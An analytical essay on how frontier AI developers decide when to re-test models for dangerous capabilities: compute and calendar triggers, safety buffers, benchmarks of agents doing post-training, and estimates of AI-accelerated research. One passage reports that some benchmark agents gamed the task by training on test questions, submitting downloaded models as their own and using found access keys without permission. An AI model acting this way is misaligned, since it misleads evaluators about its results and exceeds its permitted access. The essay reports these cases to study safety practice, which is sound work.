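A re-testing rule can fail long before progress becomes explosive if more of the gains come from sources the rule does not measure. Although a compute bottleneck would make explosive progress less likely, it would make this failure more likely, because it would limit progress most where experiments need the most compute.

Researchers can test a rewritten agent scaffold by running the agent on a few hundred tasks. Fine-tuning a small model takes hours on one chip, while a new pretraining method may need a series of large runs before anyone trusts it. Suppose, for illustration, that compute has a weight of 0.1 in scaffolding research and 0.7 in pretraining research, with σ equal to 1 for both. Ten times as much labour on the same compute then speeds up scaffolding work 7.9x and pretraining work only 2x. A shortage of compute would slow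 progress overall but shift it further towards scaffolding and light post-training, and effective compute measured on a pretrained model leaves out those gains.

The better objection is that raw compute could grow rapidly. In Anthropic's informal 2025 breakdown of yearly progress, raw compute contributed 40 percent, measured in logarithms. If automation let algorithms and post-training advance as far in one year as they used to in two, while raw compute kept growing 4.2x a year, raw compute's share would fall to 25 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent would require raw compute to grow nearly 18x a year. Companies would struggle to do that even if they spent all their new revenue on chips, so the share would probably fall. But it would not disappear, and it could even rise if automation sped up research only slightly.

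The division is imprecise, because reinforcement learning uses more and more raw compute and some algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs. Forethought's comparison of growing and fixed compute suggests that software progress would be slower without larger runs, whether humans or AI did the research.

### What AI agents can already improve

*PostTrainBench* directly tests whether agents can do one part of this work. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. It receives no training data or starter code, so it has to find data, choose a method, train the model and submit the result. *PostTrainBench* combines four models with seven target benchmarks, and renting the chip costs at most about $30 per attempt.

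In one recorded attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned to train a Google model to write short Python programs. It assembled about 203,000 training examples, filtered out those that resembled the test, and started a training run that timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error in loading the finished model, and trained again. The Google model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent in a little over nine hours, and the agent's own use of AI cost $4.62. This is ordinary engineering, but a developer could run thousands of such attempts at once.

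The results from March 2026 were modest overall. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2 percent, against 7.5 percent for the untouched models and 51.1 percent for the versions their developers had post-trained. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt raised the untouched models to 18.1 percent, so part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models the expected format. The agents sometimes did better than the developers on narrow targets. One agent trained a Google model to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions correctly, where Google's own version scored 67 percent, though Google had built its version for general use and the agent was training for that test alone.

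By November the gap had narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The best general-purpose agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 36.5 percent, against 44.8 percent for the official version and 4.5 percent for the untouched model. The agent thus achieved almost four fifths of the official version's improvement over the untouched model. In March, the best agent had achieved about a third, averaged over all four models.

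| Test | Best agent overall | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Short Python programs | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |

These scores only partly fit the idea that gains come first in work that can be checked quickly. The agent did best on function calling, where a program can verify the answer at once, and worst on creative writing. But it did almost as well as the professionals on health advice, which another model has to grade, and much worse on competition mathematics, where checking is trivial. Long reasoning helps on competition problems, and training a model to reason at length probably takes more than ten hours on one chip. The amount of compute needed for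 training may matter as much as ease of checking. Agents can also make some progress on creative writing, since one using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.2 percent on it.

Better scaffolding partly explains this progress. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise scores on *PostTrainBench* by organising the agent's work. DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative attempts at building a dataset and shares what each attempt finds. AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, training and logging. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks in bulk and records agents working through them, so that a developer can train the model to be better at post-training. Better scaffolding can thus improve post-training, which can produce a model that is better at post-training.

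Agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own, and some used access keys they found to generate data without permission. In the benchmark, another model checked for runs that had trained on test data or substituted a different model, and any run it caught received the score of the original model, before any training by the agent. A company that lets agents pursue a score needs similar checks, or some of its apparent gains will not be real.

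Evidence on training speed is thinner. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic improvements cut a language model's training time by 1 percent in 2025. Such a saving can also add to raw compute, because faster code lets a developer run more operations in the same time. There is far more room for improvement in small-scale work. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That is about 2.5x a year, and the experiments are cheap enough for agents to repeat many times. It is unclear how much of this speedup would carry over to a frontier training run.

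The same study warns that AI could become very good at narrow optimisation of this sort without improving as fast at broader work. Evaluators re-testing models would then see rapid gains on tasks with a clear score, perhaps including parts of hacking, and slower gains in areas such as laboratory biology, where feedback takes days or weeks.

### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research

Anthropic has tried to measure what agents are doing inside the company, rather than what they can do on benchmarks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

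IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. No task reached level 5, which is full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

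The jump from under 1 to 26 percent in six months may reflect a steadier change, because a scale with steps can exaggerate one. If most tasks were already close to the line between collaboration and leadership, a moderately better model would have moved many of them across it at once. Claude also graded work done by Claude models. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures, which would help with that problem, but the figures would still measure how much of the work AI leads, not how much of the progress it causes. A model might lead a quarter of the work by doing routine tasks while people still make the most important decisions.

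Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at those decisions too. In an internal experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Output figures are less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to explain what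 such numbers mean and say whether its leaders believe them. The definition matters because four times the output on tasks people give to an AI is a much smaller gain than every researcher working four times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has since studied whether all this makes models improve faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

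The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give speed-ups from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

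METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR more confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The finding about compute is the best evidence so far for the argument at the start of this section, because progress sped up without a matching increase in the quantity that a raw compute rule counts.

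Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute used in the final training run. Using a version of the production function with σ equal to 1, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. As a rough check, if both inputs grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the effect, which reduces METR's 80 percent to 44 percent.

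By the same formula, the surveys and METR's estimate are at least compatible. With experiment compute fixed, four times as much labour would speed up progress 2.1x. If experiment compute also grew, a smaller increase in labour would produce the same speedup. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, a doubled pace would be close to the ceiling in the table above and could rise little further without more chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace.

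AI help may also have had less to do with the acceleration than either METR or Tadepalli thinks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, and METR thinks that causes other than AI help probably contributed in late 2025. A one-time change of method can raise the rate for a year, but it becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the faster trend lasts.

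For re-testing, the kind of gain matters more than its cause. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration came largely from post-training. A re-test trigger based on pretraining loss would miss those gains, whether people or AI systems did the research. If METR is right about the role of AI, the mix of gains is harder to determine. A capability index measures finished models, so a faster rise in the index could come from better data, pretraining methods, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Most of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where automated research should help most, and may not extend to messier work.

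The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is understandable, since details of which methods improved would help a rival, but an outsider would need those details to work out the mix of gains. METR adds that even the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the group agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

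Pretraining may well be speeding up too. OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen faster since February 2026, and AI help may explain some of that, alongside the backlog of unused research. A trigger based on loss would register those gains. Automated research could therefore set off compute triggers more often while also producing more of the gains they miss.

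## How much capability can pass between two tests

If automated research speeds up progress, compute triggers will require tests more often, and an interval fixed in months will let more progress through. A short formula gives the size of both effects. When effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time between two tests is

T = ln K / g

Here, K is the trigger multiple, such as 4 under a 4x rule, g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, and T is in years.

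A footnote in Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the example of a year in which training compute grows 3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x, so effective compute grows 9x. g is then about 2.2, and a 4x step takes 1.39 / 2.2 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. At the same rate, OpenAI's 2x step would take 3.8 months and Google DeepMind's 6x step would take 9.8 months.

Anthropic uses the example to explain what it means by double the rate of progress, which is making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Growth multiplies, so two years at 9x a year make 81x, not 18x. Doubling the rate of progress doubles g and halves every interval. It differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that the previous wording could mean either.

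The 9x figure is only an illustration, and the real one may be higher. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated average growth from 2018 to early 2024 at about 35x a year, including an informal estimate of 3x for post-training. The table shows the months between tests at both rates and at twice each rate.

| Step | 9x a year | Doubled (81x) | 35x a year | Doubled (about 1,200x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
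| 2x | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 4x | 7.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 6x | 9.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Comparing the 35x figure with Anthropic's 4x rule is somewhat unfair, because the figure includes 3x for post-training and the rule counted only the pretrained model. Without that 3x, growth was 11.8x a year and a 4x step took 6.7 months.

That is longer than either of the calendar intervals Anthropic used, so under steady growth the calendar trigger would always have come first. A 4x step arrives before a six-month deadline only if effective compute grows more than 16x a year, which is two 4x steps. To arrive before the original three-month deadline, it would need growth of more than 256x a year. Google DeepMind's 6x step would need about 1,300x a year to arrive before its three-month deadline. At normal rates of progress, then, the calendar would trigger most re-tests, and the compute trigger was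 a backup for the occasional very large model. If effective compute grew at double the pretraining rate, a 4x step would take 3.4 months, well short of the six-month deadline.

### Three triggers under the same speed-up

The next table shows how much effective compute grows before a test is due under each of four rules applied alone. It starts from effective compute growth of 9x a year and assumes that raw compute keeps growing 3x a year at every pace of progress, so all the extra progress comes from better methods.

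| Rule | Normal pace (9x a year) | Doubled pace | Fivefold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x in measured performance | 4x after 7.6 months | 4x after 3.8 months | 4x after 1.5 months |
| 4x in raw compute | 16x after 15.1 months | 256x after 15.1 months | about 1 million x after 15.1 months |
| Every three months | 1.7x | 3x | 16x |
| Every six months | 3x | 9x | 243x |

A trigger that really measures performance still works however much progress speeds up, because it responds to the progress itself, but faster progress means more testing. If a round of testing takes a month, as Anthropic hoped in 2024, the company would spend about 1.6 months of each year testing at the normal pace of progress, 3.2 months at double that pace and nearly 8 months at five times. If the starting pace were 35x a year, a fivefold speed-up would bring a new 4x step about every four weeks, so the next round would come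 due before the last one had finished.

Some of that work is hard to speed up. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes trials that compare people who have access to a model with people who have only a search engine. These trials need good expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics. Tests of autonomous agents need realistic virtual environments and isolated machines, and if the task involves the open internet, a person has to review what the model does with its tools. AI systems could presumably build many of the environments, but they can't make the human participants work faster.

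Testing in stages would reduce the amount of testing. Anthropic's first policy allowed for running a quick multiple-choice test first, and the slow tests only if a model did well on it. This saves work until all the models do well on the quick test. After that, every round includes the slow tests, and the models are also closer to the threshold.

A trigger based on raw compute has the opposite problem. A speed-up doesn't affect it, so the developer has no extra work to do. If raw compute grows 3x a year, it takes 15.1 months to grow 4x, and by then effective compute has grown 16x at the normal pace and 256x at double that pace. A 6x safety buffer would have run out after 9.8 months at the normal pace and 4.9 months at double. With the inputs behind Anthropic's 35x estimate, raw compute grows 4.2x a year and the test comes after 11.6 months, when effective compute has grown about 31x.

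No developer wrote its rule this way, but a company could end up applying it this way if it used an outdated figure for algorithmic efficiency or had no good way to measure that efficiency. In May 2024, Anthropic said it tested models that had reached "4x the compute of our most recently tested model", omitting the word "effective". The omission may be shorthand, since the company wrote "effective compute" again a month later.

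A calendar interval stays the same length when progress speeds up, so more progress can pass between two tests. Anthropic's past year is a mild example. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate implies that the company made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year. At that rate, a six-month interval would contain about a year's worth. If the speed-up was really 1.4x, the figure METR got when it included all developers' models, six months would contain a little over eight months' worth.

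Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one sign that a model has reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is that a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Six months at the faster pace would bring as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace, or about six and a half generations. Google DeepMind described a three-month buffer for fine-tuning, and three months of progress at the 2024 pace would take about 18 days.

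OpenAI says it would halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards, so in principle such a pace should not last long. But OpenAI counts this sign only if the company can sustain the pace for several months. Three months at five times the old speed would produce 15 months of progress, and a company that tests every six months might not run a test in that time. The framework also includes an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, which would help if someone tested for it in time.

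If Google DeepMind's "3 months of fine-tuning progress" meant an amount of progress rather than calendar time, the company would test every 18 days at the fivefold pace. It would need a way to measure that progress, which developers lacked.

### Why Anthropic counted months, and why three became six

A calendar trigger relies on a guess about how fast models improve. If post-training improves models by a steady 3x a year, Anthropic's informal estimate, the gain is 1.3x after three months and 1.7x after six. A developer that trusts this rate can leave a margin of that size instead of measuring the gain. At double the pace, the six-month gain would be 3x, and at five times the pace it would be almost 16x. A developer relying only on the calendar rule would not detect that its guess had become wrong.

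Lengthening the interval from three months to six therefore allowed as much progress between tests as doubling the speed of progress would have. Anthropic made this change in October 2024 because, according to the policy's changelog, frequent rounds of testing were getting in the way of better testing.

This argument is reasonable, and the numbers support it up to a point. One good test every six months may well reveal more than two poor ones. At the normal pace, the extra three months add only about 1.3x of post-training gains, and a rushed test can easily miss more than that. In a review published with the new policy, Anthropic reported that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting. Even if chain-of-thought prompting is worth only 2x, far less than Davidson and colleagues estimated, a test without it would miss more than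 the extra three months add.

The example doesn't fit the company's case well, however, because asking a model to reason step by step takes hardly any time. A tester who forgot to do it in three months might also forget in six. The longer interval helps more with work that is inherently slow, such as running human trials and building new test environments.

The case also depends on the pace of progress. At five times the normal pace, the extra three months would bring almost 4x of post-training gains, and better elicitation would have to recover at least that much to justify the wait. Anthropic chose the six-month interval before anyone had measured a speed-up at the company, and the clause did not provide for shortening it if one occurred. The responsible scaling officer could order a test at any time, but somebody would first have to notice that progress had sped up.

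Lengthening the testing interval from three months to six would also have used up almost all of the old 6x safety buffer. At 35x a year, effective compute including post-training grows 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six. The three-month rule therefore left about three months to run the tests before growth reached 6x, while the six-month rule would have left a day or two. Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in the same update, so it never committed to both the six-month interval and the 6x buffer.

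### How long the safety buffer lasts

In the worst case, a model just fails to set off the warning at one test, and the developer goes on training. The next test starts when effective compute has grown by K, and growth continues until the results arrive. For the model to stay below the threshold, the buffer B has to cover both:

K × e^(gτ) ≤ B

Here τ is the time from the trigger to the decision, in years. Rearranged, the longest a round of testing can safely take is

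τ = ln(B / K) / g

With Anthropic's original 4x step and 6x buffer, B / K is 1.5. That slack lasts 2.2 months at the normal pace of 9x a year, and 1.1 months at double that pace, 81x a year. Anthropic's 2024 target for a round was about a month. (The target comes from a later version of the policy than the buffer.) A month-long round fits comfortably at the normal pace and leaves about three days to spare at double that pace.

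If growth starts at 35x a year, the slack lasts 1.4 months at the normal pace. At double that pace it lasts three weeks, which is shorter than the target. The old scheme could therefore absorb a speed-up of 2.2x under the lower estimate of past growth, but only about 1.4x under the higher one.

| Step and buffer | 9x a year | 81x a year | Full rounds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x step, 6x buffer | no time | no time | 1.2, then 2.5 |
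| 4x step, 6x buffer | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | 1.6, then 3.2 |
| 2x step, 6x buffer | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.2, then 6.3 |

Reducing the step from 4x to 2x is a fairly efficient way to gain time, because it doubles the number of tests but nearly triples the time available for each. At 81x growth a year, though, a one-month round of testing would begin every 1.9 months, so the same staff would spend more than half the year testing.

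A developer can also stop training while it tests. Growth during the test is then zero, so the exponential term drops out and a 4x step is safe with any buffer above 4x. In theory this is the most reliable solution, but it would delay training by about a month per round, which the buffer was meant to avoid. Engineers elsewhere could also still write a better scaffold for the model under test while training is stopped.

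### One sudden gain from post-training

The calculations so far have treated post-training as a steady addition. Suppose instead that a new method arrives all at once and is worth a 5x increase in compute, which is fairly ordinary for such techniques. As in the earlier example, models set off the warning at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. A developer tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and applies the new method the next day.

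The finished model now performs like a 495-unit model. If the developer measures the finished model, effective compute has grown 5x, so a 4x rule requires a test at once. The remaining slack of about 1.2x lasts a month at growth of 9x a year and two weeks at 81x. That is barely enough time, but the rule does trigger the test before the slack runs out.

If the developer measures only the pretrained model, as Anthropic did, the figure is still 99 units and no test is due. At 9x a year, the pretrained model reaches 120 units in about a month, which is enough to make the finished model dangerous. The compute trigger requires a test only at 396 units, more than six months after that. By then the finished model performs like one of 1,980 units, over three times the dangerous level. A six-month calendar trigger would require a test somewhat earlier, but still about five months after the finished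 model became dangerous.

Timing matters too, even with a trigger that measures the finished model. The new method might arrive just before the next test, when effective compute has already grown almost 4x. The model then jumps to nearly 20 times its last tested level, far past a 6x buffer, before anyone can begin a test. To be safe whenever the gain arrives, the buffer has to cover the step, the jump and the growth during testing:

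K × J × e^(gτ) ≤ B

With a 4x step, a sudden 5x jump and a month of testing, effective compute can grow 24x between two tests at the normal pace of progress, or 29x at double that pace. With a 6x buffer and a 4x step, the scheme could absorb a sudden gain of at most 1.5x in the worst case, and only if testing took no time.

A buffer of 24x may not be practical. The warning test would have to respond to models at 1/24 of the dangerous level, where they may show little sign of the ability, and it would raise many false alarms. The more realistic option is to re-test whenever engineers adopt a major new method, regardless of the step. A method that the testers used in the last round would not need a re-test, because J is then close to 1.

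### How the rules worked in 2024

Anthropic has published the most about following such a rule. By May 2024, it was following both triggers and had applied the full protocol to Claude 3 Opus, then its strongest model.

The first awkward case came in June, when Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported that the new model did not reach the 4x threshold. Yet the model solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. In that test, a model reads an unfamiliar code base, makes a requested change across several files and corrects its own mistakes, without internet access. This is close to the software engineering that Anthropic used as an early sign of dangerous autonomy. The 26-point gain was larger than the 17-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet of the same generation.

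According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* from October, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 78 percent of the same problems, and it too did not trigger the full protocol. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, it scored 49.0 percent, up from 22.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, solved 74 percent of the internal problems. Over these two releases, the best model's failure rate on the internal problems fell from 62 to 22 percent without the compute trigger requiring a test.

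Anthropic did not publish the calculation, so outsiders can't tell why. Perhaps most of the improvement came from post-training that the measurement did not capture. This would fit the company's attribution of the gains in risky areas to "incremental training and elicitation techniques". Or perhaps effective compute did grow by somewhat less than 4x and coding ability rises steeply over that range. In that case the measurement was right, but 4x was too large a step between tests of coding ability. Either way, a 4x rule did not trigger a re-test after a change that testers of autonomous coding would surely want to examine.

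Anthropic tested both models anyway. Its tests of the June model covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and autonomy. It set levels of concern in advance and planned to convene a council if the model exceeded any of them, but the model exceeded none. The UK's AI Safety Institute also tested the model before release, and METR made a first study of its autonomy. The compute trigger did not require a re-test, but the calendar trigger would have required Anthropic to re-test its most capable model within about three months.

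In its October 2024 review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month calendar deadline. It said the delay let teams refine their elicitation and produced better evaluations. The delay was harmless if effective compute grows 9x a year, because that is only about 2 percent in three days. But it is evidence that the schedule was tight. Even at the normal pace of progress and with a handful of models, a well-funded company that had written the rule itself could only just keep to a quarterly round.

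The same review disclosed a more serious problem. The evaluations in one domain, which Anthropic did not name, "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Without a value for B, nobody can work out how long a round of testing may take or whether the step is small enough. Assessing its own lapse, Anthropic judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. Its judgement of the risk was probably right for the models of 2024.

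### Early tests and uneven progress

A defender of fixed triggers could reply that they only set a minimum, and that developers can test sooner, as Anthropic did with the two Claude models. Anthropic wrote in June 2024 that it wanted to test regularly before releases even when its policy did not require it, partly to learn how often to test.

This is a fair defence of the company's conduct but a weaker defence of the rule. A required test matters most when a developer would prefer to skip it, such as when a rival is about to release a model. Anthropic similarly thought that specifying results in advance would protect standards from production pressures. Voluntary tests also need the same staff as required ones. During a speed-up, when extra tests would be most useful, the required tests would already take up more of their time.

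A better objection to the arithmetic itself is that progress isn't smooth. A company trains a model for some months, releases it and starts on another, so a formula based on yearly growth is a poor guide to how much effective compute the company adds in any particular month.

The objection is correct, and it mostly counts against the rules. Take a training run of 100 days that ends with 10x the effective compute of the last tested model, and suppose that effective compute rises in proportion to the computation spent so far. The model passes 4x on day 40 and 6x on day 60. The slack between them lasts 20 days, compared with 2.2 months at the yearly average rate, and a month-long test started at 4x would end with the model at 7x. This follows from training a much larger model quickly and would happen without automated research. The freedom to test early does help here, because a developer that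 started its test on day 30 would have the results by day 60.

Uneven progress reduces the testing workload. The pretrained model hardly changes between large runs, so one round per new model may be enough. A company that releases three models a year does not need eight rounds to keep up with a fivefold pace if each model is still within the buffer when it arrives, but at that pace new models would very likely exceed the buffer.

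*Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, from April. It estimates from a graph that scores on Anthropic's capability index rose about 8 points in those two months, while a similar gain had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86x to 4.28x. At the highest estimate, the two months contained about 8.6 months of progress at the earlier pace.

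Anthropic had already dropped its fixed steps by then, but the old rules can be applied to the jump. If normal progress is 9x a year, six months of progress is a 3x gain, which would not require a test under a 4x rule, while 8.6 months is 4.8x, which would. At 35x a year, the gains are 5.9x and 13x, and the second is far outside a 6x buffer. A calendar trigger of three or six months would not have required a test in any of these cases, since only two months had passed. A trigger based on measured performance is therefore better than a calendar trigger for a sudden jump, although past growth is too uncertain to tell whether a 4x rule would have required a test for this one.

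A jump can also start a faster trend, as Epoch AI found with reasoning models. After a one-off gain of J, the time left until the next test is (ln K − ln J) / g. With a 3x gain and a 4x step, that is 1.6 months at 9x a year, and half as long if g then doubles. A developer that had planned to test every 7.6 months would need to have a full round of tests ready within weeks.

Abilities can appear suddenly even when effective compute grows smoothly. In its *Reflections*, Anthropic hoped that the scaling laws leading to dangerous capabilities would be smooth, but observed that each new generation of models has emergent capabilities that make the next generation hard to anticipate. When an ability appears within a single doubling, as in the earlier example, a model with a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute and one with a third may both score close to zero, so no pass mark could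 provide a 6x buffer.

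## What replaced the fixed steps in 2025 and 2026

By the end of February 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all stopped using fixed multiples of effective compute to decide when to re-test. Their newer rules refer directly to capability, so they cover improvements from any source, but they rely on staff to notice an improvement and judge whether it is large enough to matter. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies choose their own conditions for light testing but have to update their reports on a schedule.

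| Rule | When a full assessment or report is due | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | The company reassesses its tests "as needed" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially more capable and this could undermine the case for its safety | Checks for material change after post-training runs |
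| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | A separate analysis of a released model that is "significantly more capable", or of a significantly riskier internal model |
| EU code, July 2025 | Before release, then at least every six months for a company's most capable models | Lighter tests at trigger points the company sets |

### The new clauses

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that its rule covers. The first two are every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including important agents that only its own staff use. The other two are a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, and an incremental update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

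OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, "without as much training as the previous paradigm". That is a good reason to stop counting training compute, but OpenAI did not make that argument in the framework. The framework's change log lists twelve key changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, and does not mention the old 2x step.

To keep up with frequent releases, OpenAI divided its tests into two tiers. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or trials in a biology laboratory. This would ease the workload that fixed steps create during a speed-up, because a company can run automated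 tests at every release. But the automated tests only approximate the dangerous ability, and OpenAI relies on periodic deep dives to check that the approximation still holds. It does not say how often these take place.

Google DeepMind dropped its 6x and three-month figures in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. The current version, 3.1, lists the dates of versions 2.0 and 3.0 without describing what changed in them or mentioning the old figures. Google DeepMind still keeps a safety buffer by setting "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, so that a warning comes before a model can reach a critical level between two assessments. It no longer expresses this gap as a multiple or in months.

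After a post-training run, the company compares checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, with the last one that went through a full assessment. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may add light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. A full assessment follows only if the model has materially improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. The second condition saves work when a model is far below every threshold. It is harder to apply near a threshold, because the company would need the full assessment to know how near the model is.

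Google DeepMind's framework is also the only one of the three with a clause about the pace of progress. If progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, the company "may" test more often or move the alert thresholds. The old calendar triggers lacked this adjustment, although the company has not committed to making it. The alert thresholds can also move the other way. When a model sets off an alert, the company may reset the alert if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company under pressure to release a model could do the same for worse reasons.

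Anthropic replaced its triggers with a publishing deadline. Under its July 2026 policy, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. A report may describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report. In seven months, effective compute grows 3.6x at the 9x yearly rate used earlier, and 13x if growth is twice as fast (81x a year).

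The off-cycle analyses are meant to close this gap. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company does not quantify "significantly" in either case. The 30 days run from the determination, so an internal model can be in use for longer than that before anyone outside the company hears about it.

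The EU code has the most detailed list of possible triggers. It asks companies to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute, who has access to the model or what tools it can use. A company could therefore still set a 4x rule under the code. The code also requires companies to send the EU's AI Office an updated report when they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. Its examples of such reasons include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to send the update before the changed model reaches the EU market.

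The code allows at most six months between updates for a company's most capable models. Exceptions apply if, for example, the model has not changed since the last report or the company will release a more capable model within a month.

### Better algorithms, post-training and scaffolding

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the difference these rules make. It did far better than Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's internal coding test without reaching the 4x threshold. OpenAI's current rule would cover such a model simply because it is a frontier model due for release. Anthropic's would probably call for a separate analysis, because it would be hard to argue that such a large gain was insignificant. Under Google DeepMind's rule, the gain would surely count as material, but a full assessment would also depend on how close the company thought the model was to a threshold.

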